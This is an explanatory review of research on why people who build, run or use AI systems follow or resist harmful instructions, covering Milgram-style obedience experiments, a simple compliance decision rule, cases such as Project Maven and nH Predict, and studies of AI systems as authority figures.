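# What predicts whether people who build, run or use AI systems carry out harmful instructions

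## Who receives harmful instructions and what they can do about them

Many harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI) need a person to carry out an instruction. For example, an engineer may train a model for a purpose she thinks is wrong, a claims worker may end a payment on the date a program projected, or an analyst may pass on a target that software selected. A harmful instruction is one that comes from someone with authority or money and would wrongly injure others if anyone followed it. It may be lawful, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful. Whoever gives the instruction is the principal, and whoever has to carry it out is the agent. The agent is usually a person, but in some work it is now software.

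Since the 1960s, psychologists, lawyers and organisational researchers have studied why some people carry out harmful instructions and others do not. They point to the authority behind the instruction, how directly the person sees the harm (exposure), and whether the person expects to have to justify the act to someone who can reward or punish them (accountability). They also point to pay and career, and to how the organisation treated earlier harms and objectors. These researchers mostly observed students, soldiers and people in other industries, and rarely people who work with AI.

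*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. Of the 181 who answered whether their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical, 68 said it had. Respondents judged for themselves what was unethical, and their complaints ranged from undisclosed data collection to apps that blind users cannot operate, so the figure doesn't measure how often people are told to do grave harm.

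### Four groups

Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that applied AI to drone video, involved three groups of agents in one chain of work. The first group is the staff who build models, here the Google engineers who built the software. According to the AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, one of these engineers, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post, and many of her colleagues feared that the military would use the technology to single out people to kill.

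The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images to a contractor then called CrowdFlower, whose crowd workers marked buildings, trees and other objects so that the model could learn to tell them apart. Sites of this kind pay as little as a dollar an hour. An account executive at the company confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. Some other contractors, such as cloud engineers who keep a customer's servers running, at least know who the customer is.

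The last people in the chain were the government users, Air Force analysts who were to use the software to sort thousands of hours of video and choose targets. A benefits official who acts on a model's fraud score belongs to the same group.

Operators run or supervise a system that is already in use. The clearest example of their position is a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that projects how long a patient will need rehabilitation in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1% of the projected days, and disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*, summarising an investigation by the news outlet STAT, adds that the target applied whether or not Medicare's rules justified more days. UnitedHealth told Healthcare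 Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage and that the suit has no merit.

### Unlawful, lawful and disputed instructions

If naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, did make staff end stays that Medicare's rules covered, the instruction was probably unlawful. An agent can cite the unlawfulness of an instruction as a reason to refuse it, and soldiers sometimes have a duty to refuse. But an employee with a target to meet and a projected end date for a stay may have no easy way of knowing whether ending that stay is lawful.

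Other harmful instructions are legal. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, one practitioner noted that the main web accessibility guidelines are a suggestion, not a requirement, and others described teams that put accessibility aside for speed or budget. Agents themselves seem to see less reason to refuse an instruction when it is legal. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, a laboratory study in which volunteers received orders to give another person mildly painful shocks, cautions that people who judge an act immoral do not necessarily refuse to do it, especially when the order is legal.

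People who receive an instruction may disagree about whether it is harmful. Some engineers regard a military contract as complicity in killing, while others regard the same contract as a service to their country. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in autumn 2019. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. When Google let its Maven contract lapse, 59% supported the decision and 9% opposed it. The American public gave the US military a trust rating of 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 3, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73.

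Someone who carries out a disputed instruction may have overcome a moral objection or never had one, and an observer can't easily tell which. Laboratory researchers mostly avoid this problem by choosing an act that nearly everyone thinks is wrong. AI companies rarely give their staff instructions that are so clearly wrong. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI, Musk's AI company, asked employees on its human data team to sign a waiver pledging to work with profane and sexual content. Some people would see nothing wrong with that, but anyone who came to object later would have had to break a signed promise as well as refuse the task.

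### The range of responses

A person who receives a harmful instruction can comply, comply under protest, delay, refuse, report the instruction to someone who may be able to stop it, or resign. Refusing means openly declining. Stalling for a month counts as delay, and objecting in a meeting but then doing the work counts as complying under protest.

People often try several of these responses in turn. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a guide to teaching ethics to mathematicians, advises students to object first, to the employer or to peers, since that alone may change the request. Any threat of dismissal comes later. The primer's example of someone who left is Jacob Coxon, a mathematics graduate who quit Anthropic over what he saw as AI's threat to humanity. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, describes a different order of events. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says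 He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim alleges in a lawsuit that he complained repeatedly to his supervisors about the safety of the company's Grok chatbot, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give a presentation to its leadership. By his account he objected and reported, but a study that counted only refusals or resignations would miss him.

*To defy or not to defy* (2012) reports an experiment with 149 students in Amsterdam. The experimenter told each student about a sensory-deprivation study in which people had panicked and hallucinated, and in which he had ignored two participants who asked to stop. He then asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part in a repeat of the study, without mentioning the bad effects. He left the student alone in a room with a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to an ethics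 committee. The paper's main result is that 76.5% obeyed, 14.1% disobeyed and 9.4% blew the whistle.

Nine of the 14 whistleblowers had written the message before they reported it. If writing the message counts as compliance, 123 of the 149 participants complied, or 83%. A researcher who counted only the reports in the mailbox would find the 14 whistleblowers but miss the 21 people who refused to write the message and did not report. The experimenter noticed that most of those 21 decided in the first room and then took little interest in anything around them. The paper suggests that it may not have occurred to them that they could do more.

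When orders are repeated, researchers also have to decide how much refusal counts as disobedience. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* gave 53 military officer cadets a long series of trials with orders to shock another person. Every cadet refused at least once. About two thirds refused in at least 10% of trials (62% in one run, 66% in the other), and only six cadets refused in more than 90%. Depending on the threshold, either all of the cadets disobeyed or about one in nine did. Late refusal is also common. In *Defying Unjust Authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) ordered participants to make 15 increasingly hostile remarks to a man who kept failing a test. Only 30% continued to the end, but those who stopped partway had often insulted him already. When an agent stops can matter more to the person being harmed than whether the agent stops at all.

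### A simple decision rule

It helps to have one expression to hang the findings on. Suppose that a person complies when

**B + qR > M + pS**

B is the reward for complying, such as a bonus or a promotion. R is the punishment for refusing, from a bad review to dismissal, and q is the chance of receiving it. M and S weigh against complying. M is the moral loss, in the person's own eyes or those of others, from doing something they think wrong. S is the punishment for having complied, and p is the chance of being held to account. Both chances are the person's own estimates, which may be badly off. A salary the person would lose by refusing is counted in R, so it is not counted again in B.

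| What changes | Term it moves | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| A respected authority, a cause the agent believes in, peers who go along | M | down |
| Direct sight of the harm | M | up |
| An expectation of having to answer for the act | p, S | up |
| Bonuses, equity, promotion | B | up |
| Savings, scarce skills, other job offers | R | down |
| A record of punishing objectors | q | up |
| A record of overlooking earlier harms | p | down |

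Some predictors belong in more than one row. An authority can also punish, which raises q. Peers who refuse together lower q because an employer cannot easily dismiss them all.

Because q and R are multiplied, a threat has little force on someone who doubts that it is serious or who could bear it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* contrasts an employee with a mortgage and a family, whom the words "you'll be fired" may bring back into line, with one who thinks a mathematician can always find another job. The employer makes the same threat to both, so q may well be equal, but R differs. Similarly, a severe penalty that nobody expects to be enforced adds almost nothing to pS.

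As written, the rule compares compliance with open refusal. The other responses change the values of its terms. Complying and then reporting anonymously keeps B, leaves q close to zero and removes part of M, which may be why it was the more common way of reporting in Amsterdam. Delay has similar advantages as long as the principal cannot tell it from ordinary difficulty with the task. Someone who resigns accepts much of R at once, without waiting to see whether they would be punished.

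There is no separate term for character, so any effect of character would have to appear as a higher or lower M. The Amsterdam study measured six personality traits and found no significant difference among those who obeyed, refused and reported. Two of those groups had only 21 and 14 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

The rule organises evidence. Nobody has fitted it to data, and anyone can explain away a result that doesn't fit by assuming afterwards that M was small. The rule also fails outright in two kinds of case.

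One factor is habit. The students in *To defy or not to defy* could withdraw at any time without penalty, so the expected penalty for refusing, qR, was close to zero, and the reward was only a vague promise of paid work later. Three quarters still complied. "That was the task, so I executed that," one explained. People do make excuses afterwards, but this doesn't sound like someone who weighed the four terms before complying. *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* tested something close to pS by telling half of its participants that they would later change places with the person they were shocking. This did not visibly reduce obedience. Of the 20 people who were told this, 18 pressed every button, compared with 17 of the 20 who were not. Samples this small cannot rule out a moderate effect, and obedience was so high in both groups that there was little room for a difference to appear.

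The other failure comes when the agent does not see the harm. M then plays no part in the decision, however scrupulous the person is. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes Somali speakers in Kenya, one of them in a refugee camp, who transcribed recordings for the data company Appen without learning who wanted them. Appen held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Two of the contracts mention Somali, but the reporters could not establish that these workers' tasks were part of them. GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* cites a 2024 investigation which found that gig workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly helped to build AI systems used to suppress dissent in Russia. Workers who find out afterwards go on blaming themselves, according to Joan Kinyua, who leads an association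 of data labellers in Kenya, but by then the work is done. Better-placed staff have a milder form of the problem. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, only about a third of practitioners said it was always clear how their code would affect users.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Laboratory experiments are the best evidence on causes because the researcher sets the conditions and watches what people do. Their weakness here is that participants have less at stake than AI engineers. An undergraduate who takes part for €7 or course credit has no mortgage that depends on the decision, no colleagues nearby and no years of work in the project. Experiments can therefore suggest whether a predictor makes an AI engineer more or less likely to carry out harmful instructions, but not what share of engineers would refuse.

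Surveys of intentions reach the relevant people, but they record what people expect to do, which may not match what they would do. Among the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Of those who opposed such work, 75% said they would avoid the project themselves and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. When a separate group of 138 Amsterdam students read a description of the sensory-deprivation experiment, 3.6% predicted that they would obey. Their prediction for the average student was 18.8%, but 76.5% of participants obeyed in the laboratory. *Beliefs about Obedience Levels in Studies Conducted within the Milgram Paradigm* reports that people also underestimate obedience in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which a scientist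 tells participants to give a stranger electric shocks.

The AI researchers' survey answers may need less discounting than the students' answers, because the students were imagining something very strange, while the researchers had recently watched Google's staff face a similar choice. The closest thing to a check is Maven, where more than 3,000 employees signed the petition and "several" quit, according to The Intercept. The gap between signing and leaving is far wider there than the survey answers suggest, even allowing that Maven was not an autonomous weapon and that a threat to resign leaves no public record.

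Olson and colleagues surveyed practitioners who had seen ethical problems in their employer's software. Of these, 25% said they could rarely or never intervene, 19% said they rarely or never told more senior colleagues, and 27% of those who answered said that speaking up rarely or never changed the product. People who spoke up often also tended to report more influence, but the survey can't show whether this is because speaking up works or because people speak up where someone listens. The researchers also didn't ask what the 68 people who received an unethical request went on to do.

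Case inquiries, which draw on court papers, leaked documents and interviews, give the most direct evidence of the instruction. They can show what the principal wanted, what threat accompanied the instruction and who knew about it. But a case usually becomes public because somebody objected, so these inquiries miss people who complied quietly. Much of the evidence from AI cases is also one side's allegation, as with Kim and nH Predict.

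Field data would cover everyone who received an instruction and what each of them did. Employers and armies hold such records but have little reason to publish them. For AI staff, the best public substitute is a count of signatures like the one at Google, but such a count does not show how many people knew about the project, disliked it and kept working.

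## Authority, belief in the cause and the example of peers

Much of the evidence on authority goes back to experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University between August 1961 and May 1962. He told volunteers from the general public that they were helping with research on how punishment affects learning, and gave each the role of "teacher". The "learner" was an actor.

*Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter by Uzelac and Yang, describes Milgram's procedure. The learner sat in an adjoining room, wearing electrodes. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labelled from "Slight Shock" to "XXX". The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words and had to press the next switch up after each wrong answer. The machine gave no real shocks, and the learner made mistakes on purpose. At 150 volts he demanded to be released, at 300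 he refused to answer, and after 315 he fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, the experimenter, a man in a grey lab coat, used four prods in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." Milgram counted teachers as obedient only if they reached 450 volts.

In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 62.5% of the teachers gave the maximum shock, about 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted after reading the protocol. The more familiar figure of 65% is one more person out of 40. Milgram ran 23 versions. The table shows how the rate varied across the main ones, using figures from his 1974 book.

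| Version | Share who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, within hearing | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| Another person presses the switches while the teacher reads the questions | 92.5% |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | about 20% |
| An apparent fellow volunteer gives the orders | 20% |
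| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 0% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Offices in the industrial city of Bridgeport instead of Yale | 47.5% |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, people obeyed the experimenter much less often once he left the room, and almost never when a second experimenter contradicted him. For the same reasons, employees may find it easier to refuse an instruction that comes from a distant head office or that their managers openly disagree about, though the effect could be smaller because their jobs are at stake.

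### Pooled results and later replications

Most versions had 40 participants and some had only 20, so comparing them is risky. When the study moved to Bridgeport, the count fell from 25 people in 40 to 19. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, although textbooks often cite it as proof that a prestigious setting matters.

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of the 23 versions of Milgram's experiment. They left out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in the pooled versions, 43.6% obeyed. The researchers coded 14 features of the versions and used logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to obedience when the others are held constant.

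Obedience fell as the learner came closer and when the learner was the teacher's friend or relative. It also fell when the experimenter was absent, when two experimenters contradicted each other, and when nobody told the teacher to raise the voltage. The Bridgeport setting had no reliable effect (p = 0.30), and neither did the learner mentioning heart trouble at the start or insisting beforehand on being free to leave.

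Obedience dropped sharply when fellow teachers refused, but rose only slightly when they pressed for stronger shocks, and the rise was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). One reason may be that most people were already obeying the experimenter, so peers who agreed with him added little. Peers who refuse show a hesitant person that other people think the act is wrong, which raises M in the decision rule, and that someone can refuse without anything terrible happening, which lowers q. Milgram's data can't show which of these reduced obedience.

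Several features in the regression, including refusal by peers and disagreement between experimenters, occurred in only one version, so the analysis cannot separate their effects from those of anything else unusual about that version. After adjustment for the other features, obedience was, oddly, somewhat higher when a peer gave the orders than when a scientist did. Haslam and colleagues suspect this is an artefact, because the features overlap. In both versions where a peer took charge, the experimenter had also left the room. Uzelac and Yang write that the pooled analysis found the legitimacy of the science to matter most, but neither the result for the setting nor the result for peers in charge supports that.

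In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's experiment with more safeguards. He stopped each session soon after the learner's protest at 150 volts, because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end, at 450 volts. He screened out people who might react badly, told everyone several times that they could leave and keep their payment, and had a clinical psychologist run the sessions. Uzelac and Yang report that 70% were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's comparable version, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of how many would have gone on to 450 volts, because it requires assuming that Burger's participants would have behaved like Milgram's after 150 volts.

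Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse first, and they continued as often as the other participants. In Milgram's version with rebellious peers, only 10% continued, but Milgram used two refusers and Burger used one. People may dismiss a lone objector as eccentric but start to see refusal as the norm when a second person joins. If so, one colleague's refusal may have little effect on AI staff, while a petition with thousands of names, like the one at Google over Maven, could have more. No experiment has compared the two in a company.

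A Polish team repeated Burger's procedure in 2015 and found that 90% complied fully. Participants were about three times as likely to stop when the learner was a woman, but so few stopped that the difference could be chance. The sex of the person giving orders seems to matter little. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment in which people followed harmful orders from a woman as readily as from a man.

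### Surrendered responsibility or belief in the cause

Milgram thought that people facing an authority enter what he called an agentic state. They stop seeing themselves as responsible for their actions and become, in his words, "an instrument carrying out the wishes of others". On this account, M shrinks because the person blames the wrong on whoever gave the order.

The rival explanation, engaged followership, comes from the psychologists Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and their colleagues. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the science and trusted the experimenter as its representative. In their view, participants could know they were hurting the learner, and dislike it, but still think the research was worth the pain. Milgram came close to this idea in an unpublished notebook, where he wrote that participants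 had come to contribute to an important scientific enterprise and not to form a relationship with the learner (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022, *Engaged followership and toxic science*).

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Milgram was right, an organisation that wants its staff to refuse harmful instructions should keep reminding them that they are responsible for what they do. If people follow such instructions because they believe in the project, they already accept responsibility and think they are doing good, so reminders may achieve little. They would respond instead to evidence that the project does not deserve their loyalty.

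Several findings count against the agentic state, at least in its strong form. Participants sweated, trembled and laughed nervously, and many tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read out the options. People who had stopped noticing the victim would not do that. But someone can notice a victim's suffering, be upset by it and still think the experimenter is to blame, so the distress refutes only part of Milgram's idea. In support of another part, a later study by Burger and two colleagues found that a sense of personal responsibility mattered a good deal in people's decisions to stop, while concern for the learner could make them reluctant without making them refuse.

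The same study found that people became less likely to comply as the prods grew more forceful. This is limited evidence against theories of obedience to orders, because only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth and most forceful prod, and they were the most ready to leave. *Nothing by mere authority* (Haslam, Reicher and Birney, 2014) compared different prods in an online task. Participants continued longer the more a prod appealed to the goals of the science, and stopped sooner the more it resembled an order. Employees may therefore be more likely to do harmful work if a manager explains why it serves the mission than if the manager just insists.

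Participants' later explanations give engaged followership modest support. Of 46 Milgram participants whose interviews other researchers analysed, 11 said without prompting that they had continued because the experiment was important. Reicher, Alexander Haslam and a colleague asked social psychologists and students to rate how strongly a teacher would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in 15 of Milgram's versions. Obedience was higher in versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more identification with the learner. However, some of the psychologists may have known the results of those versions, and none of the ratings came from the people who gave the shocks.

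Evidence also comes from outside Milgram's procedure. In two experiments with about 150 people each, *Sacrificing Animals in the Name of Scientific Authority* had participants give a large fish, in reality a robot, as many as 12 doses of a toxic chemical. Participants harmed the fish more when the researchers had first put them in a pro-science frame of mind.

A virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment produced more mixed results. Participants who identified more with science reported less stress, but they also hesitated more and helped the learner more. Uzelac and Yang take this as support for engaged followership. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* explicitly makes no such claim, because the researchers had not made a specific prediction about how identification would affect concern for the learner.

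Other explanations don't depend on either view. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a recent study of the agentic state, lists several from earlier work: a social norm against openly defying authority, surprise at an unexpected role, and a tendency to continue what one has started. The last fits Milgram's procedure especially well. The first switch delivers a harmless 15 volts, and each later step is only slightly worse than the one before, so a teacher who wants to stop has to explain why this shock is wrong when the previous one was acceptable. An engineer whose work grows more harmful in small steps is in much the same position.

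### Birney's experiments on "hard" and "soft" science

If people continue with an unpleasant task because they believe in science, they should continue for longer when the research looks more scientific. Birney and colleagues tested this online. Participants saw up to 30 photographs of groups of people, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. For each photograph, they had to pick an insulting adjective, such as "stupid" or "cruel", from a list of five. The task became more unpleasant as the groups became more likeable, and participants could press a stop button at any time. The researchers told some participants that the study came from a cognitive neuroscience group and others that it came from a social science group, and counted how many photographs each person completed.

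The first study used 198 postgraduate students, who took part without pay. Those in the neuroscience condition completed 22.8 photographs on average, and those in the social science condition 18.1. The averages differed by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), a medium-sized effect. The researchers had not registered this prediction in advance.

They did register it for the second study, which recruited 520 paid participants through Prolific. The averages were 27.5 and 25.8 (d = 0.26, p = 0.043). But this result covers only 396 people, because Birney and colleagues excluded 124 whose written comments showed that they hadn't understood the task or left it unclear whether they had. Whoever coded the comments did not know which condition each person was in, so the exclusions were probably not biased. When the researchers included everyone, the effect disappeared (p = 0.98).

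A third study, run in December 2020 with 382 participants who all reported fluent English, found no difference between the conditions (p = 0.56). Birney and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science by then, citing the fact that participants rated the two fields as equally important. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and participants still rated neuroscience as the "harder" science by a wide margin.

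In the fourth study the researchers asked 306 people how scientific the task had seemed, but did not vary how they described it. They report that people who found it more scientific also trusted the researchers more and disliked the task less, and that people with these attitudes tended to complete more photographs. Yet the correlation between how scientific the study seemed and how many photographs people completed was only 0.01. If belief in science keeps people going, that correlation should be larger.

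The task may also be poorly suited to finding the effect. More than 60% of participants in the last three studies finished all 30 photographs, which leaves little room for anyone to go further. No one in the room gave orders or appeared to suffer. Together, the four studies give weak support to the claim that the prestige of a cause increases compliance. A banner with a picture of a brain is a poor substitute for deep commitment, such as that of an engineer who regards a military contract as service to the country, so the studies don't test whether such commitment increases compliance.

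### Did the participants believe in the shocks?

An old objection to Milgram's obedience experiments is that many participants saw through the deception. They could reason that Yale would not let a volunteer die in a memory experiment, and that the experimenter was calm because he knew the learner was safe. Participants who believed this had not agreed to hurt anyone, even if they pressed the last switch.

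Milgram's follow-up questionnaire partly supports the objection. About 56% of participants said they had fully believed that the learner was receiving painful shocks, and another 24% had some doubts but thought he probably was. In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues examined an unpublished analysis by one of Milgram's assistants. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, participants who fully believed in the shocks stopped at a lower voltage, on average, than those who did not. If that difference is real, Milgram's obedience rates overstate how many people will knowingly hurt someone on command.

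Defenders reply that people who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to say later that they had never believed the shocks were real. A questionnaire filled in after the experiment cannot show whether doubt allowed them to continue or they only claimed it as an excuse.

Strong reactions such as sweating and trembling, cited in another reply, don't prove that participants believed the victim was real. Participants in the virtual-reality version knew that the victim was a computer character, and they too hesitated and tried to help him.

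Experiments without a pretended victim avoid the problem of disbelief. In 1972 Charles Sheridan and Richard King ordered students to give real electric shocks to a puppy, and 20 of 26 continued to the end. The Amsterdam students who wrote to their friends had no shock machine to doubt, and most of them obeyed too. They may still have doubted the study itself, but together these experiments make it unlikely that disbelief explains most obedience. The pattern across Milgram's versions is more reliable than his exact percentages, although it could also be distorted if some versions were more convincing than others.

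### Individual traits

Burger measured empathy and the desire for control, and each had at most a very small effect on who continued. Men and women in his study did not differ significantly. Women's apparently higher obedience in Milgram's data disappeared once the pooled analysis controlled for the other features of the experiments, only one version of which used women. The six personality traits measured in the Amsterdam study were no better as predictors.

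Attitudes towards the specific task predict behaviour somewhat better. In Birney and colleagues' first study, trust in scientists correlated with the number of photographs completed at r = 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between people. Dislike of the task correlated with it at -0.35 in the third study and -0.25 in the fourth. But participants reported their dislike after they had stopped or finished, and someone who has just insulted 30 groups of people has a motive to understate that dislike.

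These findings don't rule out an effect of character. In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 15 people refused and 25 did not, although all 40 had the same room, script and experimenter. Something about them, or about how they understood the situation, must have differed. General personality questionnaires may be too broad to detect it. Burger's screening may also have hidden some effects, because it excluded people with psychiatric disorders or a good knowledge of psychology and so left a more uniform group. Employers still have no known test for identifying people who will resist harmful instructions.

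### When the instruction comes from an AI

Software now sets targets and assigns tasks for some workers. The evidence is mixed on whether people resist instructions from a machine more readily than instructions from a person, as we would expect if obedience depends on respect for a human authority.

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports an experiment with 977 Americans on Prolific. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents, and one coin vanished every second. Participants could press a button to stop the loss and keep the remaining coins. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20 of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and half read that another Prolific user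 had.

Participants followed the rule at almost the same rate whether it came from ChatGPT (64.3%) or a person (63.9%). The researchers also tested whether the two groups were equivalent, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference. They had set 6.7 percentage points as the largest gap they would consider negligible, and the plausible range for the true difference lay within that limit. Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but neither their trust in the rule setter nor their attitude to AI predicted whether they complied.

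The disapproval participants expected from other people mattered much more. Suri and colleagues asked them whether they would follow the rule if various shares of others disapproved of breaking it. When a human set the rule, the share who said they would comply rose from 44% if almost nobody disapproved to 80% if almost everyone did. When ChatGPT set it, the share rose from 44% to 74%. Roughly a third said they would follow the rule whatever others thought, and about one in six said they would never follow it.

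In four other online experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, a supervisor gave people an unethical instruction. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to cut the pay of a single parent with a two-year-old child. They proposed a cut of between $0 and $5,000. Their supervisor, either a senior human specialist or an AI program, then told them to make it $4,151, saying that a single parent would probably miss more days of work. Participants then gave a final figure. The researchers measured how far participants moved from their first figure towards the supervisor's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adherence).

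People moved less for the AI supervisor, with an average of 0.24 against 0.31 for the human (d = 0.24). In the fourth experiment, participants recommended a bonus for a partner in the study and believed the money was real. The supervisor told them to offer only 8 cents because single parents of young children are often tired. The averages were 0.29 for the AI and 0.40 for the human (d = 0.29). In every experiment, people complied less with the AI supervisor than with the human one, but their compliance never came close to zero.

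The researchers thought that people might discount an AI because they see it as lacking a mind, meaning the ability to feel and plan. Their results only partly support this. When the instructions described a human as having little empathy and foresight, participants followed that person no more than they followed the AI. However, giving the AI a human voice and telling participants that it had emotions made them see it as having more of a mind, but they did not follow it more.

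These results may be compatible with those from Bonn. Following the coin rule harmed only the person who followed it, so M was close to zero no matter who had set the rule. Cutting a single parent's pay harms someone else, and the supervisor's reason for doing it was a prejudice. Someone uneasy about such an order may look to the supervisor for reassurance that somebody has considered the harm to people, and a program may provide less of that reassurance than a human would.

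The experiments also differed in which human they compared with the AI. In Bonn it was an anonymous stranger with no rank, but in the pay experiments it was a senior colleague who, in the story, controlled the participant's promotion. The AI had the same formal powers as the colleague, but participants may have taken its powers less seriously. An AI could therefore have as much authority as a stranger but less than a boss. Human researchers also presented the rule on the screen in both Bonn conditions, so participants may have been complying with the researchers.

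The size of the Bonn sample doesn't explain the difference. By a rough conversion, an effect as large as those in the pay experiments would have produced a gap of about ten percentage points in the coin task, well outside the range that Suri and colleagues found plausible.

All of these experiments tested human and machine authorities separately, but at work an instruction often comes from both. The nH Predict plaintiffs describe such a case. They say managers enforced the program's dates, so staff would have faced that pressure even if they doubted the program.

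## How closely people see the harm

In Milgram's obedience experiments, participants playing the teacher obeyed less often the closer they were to the learner. They had the same reasons to think they were hurting him whether he sat in the next room or beside them, but those beside him saw and felt much more of the harm. So exposure has two parts, seeing the harm and knowing about it. An organisation can keep its staff from seeing a harm they know about, or from knowing about it at all.

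People who are physically far from the harm usually don't see it. Suppose an air force wants more strikes and asks an intelligence unit for more targets. Software produces a list of names, an officer at a desk approves one, and an aircrew bombs a house in another city. The officer knows that the approval may kill someone but never sees the house. Distance is a poor measure of how much people see, though. A drone operator on another continent may watch a man and his family on video for days, while an artillery crew much closer to the target sees only coordinates.

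Division of labour weakens the link between each person's act and the harm. An insurer that wants shorter nursing-home stays can have one team train a model on past stays, another set targets based on its projections, and a third tell patients when their cover ends. When a patient who still can't walk goes home because their cover has ended, each employee has done something that looks like ordinary office work and can point to someone else who made the decision.

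When whoever gives the instructions conceals the purpose, the worker may not know about the harm. The crowd workers who labelled satellite images for Project Maven did the first step in a process that ended with analysts choosing targets, but as far as they knew, they had no decision to make about targets.

### What orders do to the sense of having acted

The psychologist Emilie Caspar has spent a decade studying whether following orders weakens people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Asking people directly invites excuses, so she and her colleagues measure it indirectly. People who press a key and then hear a tone tend to judge the gap between the two as shorter if they pressed the key voluntarily than if something else moved their finger. Psychologists call this temporal binding. A longer estimate is supposed to indicate a weaker sense of agency.

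In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested pairs of volunteers, who took turns as agent and victim. In one group, the agent could press a key to take money from the victim. In the other, the key gave the victim a real, painful shock and earned the agent money. A second key did no harm. A tone followed either key after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay. Agents chose freely between the keys in one set of 60 trials. In another set, the experimenter stood beside them and told them which key to press each time.

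In the first experiment, with a little under 60 people, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds when agents chose freely and 437 when they followed orders, a large effect (partial eta squared 0.31). In the second experiment, with only about 20 people, the averages were 366 and 425. Those people also rated how responsible they had felt, and the average fell from 87% to 35% under orders (d = 2.19). Scalp electrodes also showed a weaker early brain response to the tone under orders.

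Estimates lengthened just as much when people were ordered to do no harm. Being ordered to do something therefore seems to weaken people's sense of agency, whether or not it involves hurting someone. The experiment didn't test whether a weaker sense of agency makes people obey.

In a later brain-imaging study, *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020), participants gave shocks of the same known strength under orders and by choice, and rated them as less painful when obeying. Under orders they also showed less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, two regions that respond both to one's own pain and to the sight of someone else's. A pattern of brain activity that researchers associate with guilt was weaker too. These regions have other functions, so the scans alone can't establish that participants felt less empathy. Together with the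 pain ratings, though, they suggest that an order can weaken people's response to a victim's pain even when the victim is in plain view.

Other researchers have had mixed results with the time estimates. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues repeated the money version online with 45 people in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time* (2024). A recording gave the orders, and the victim was fictitious. The time estimates averaged 348 milliseconds for free choices and 370 for forced ones. This difference was reliable but only about a third as large as in the first 2016 experiment. The online setting may have added noise, and the researchers didn't check whether participants believed the victim was real.

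*Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (2023) found no significant effect of coercion on the time estimates (p = 0.15), but its analysis included fewer than 30 people and could easily have missed a modest effect. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, civilians showed the usual difference between coerced and free choices, but junior officer cadets gave long estimates even when they were free to choose. Caspar's team suspected that the military environment caused this, because civilians who thought they would suit military life did not show the same pattern.

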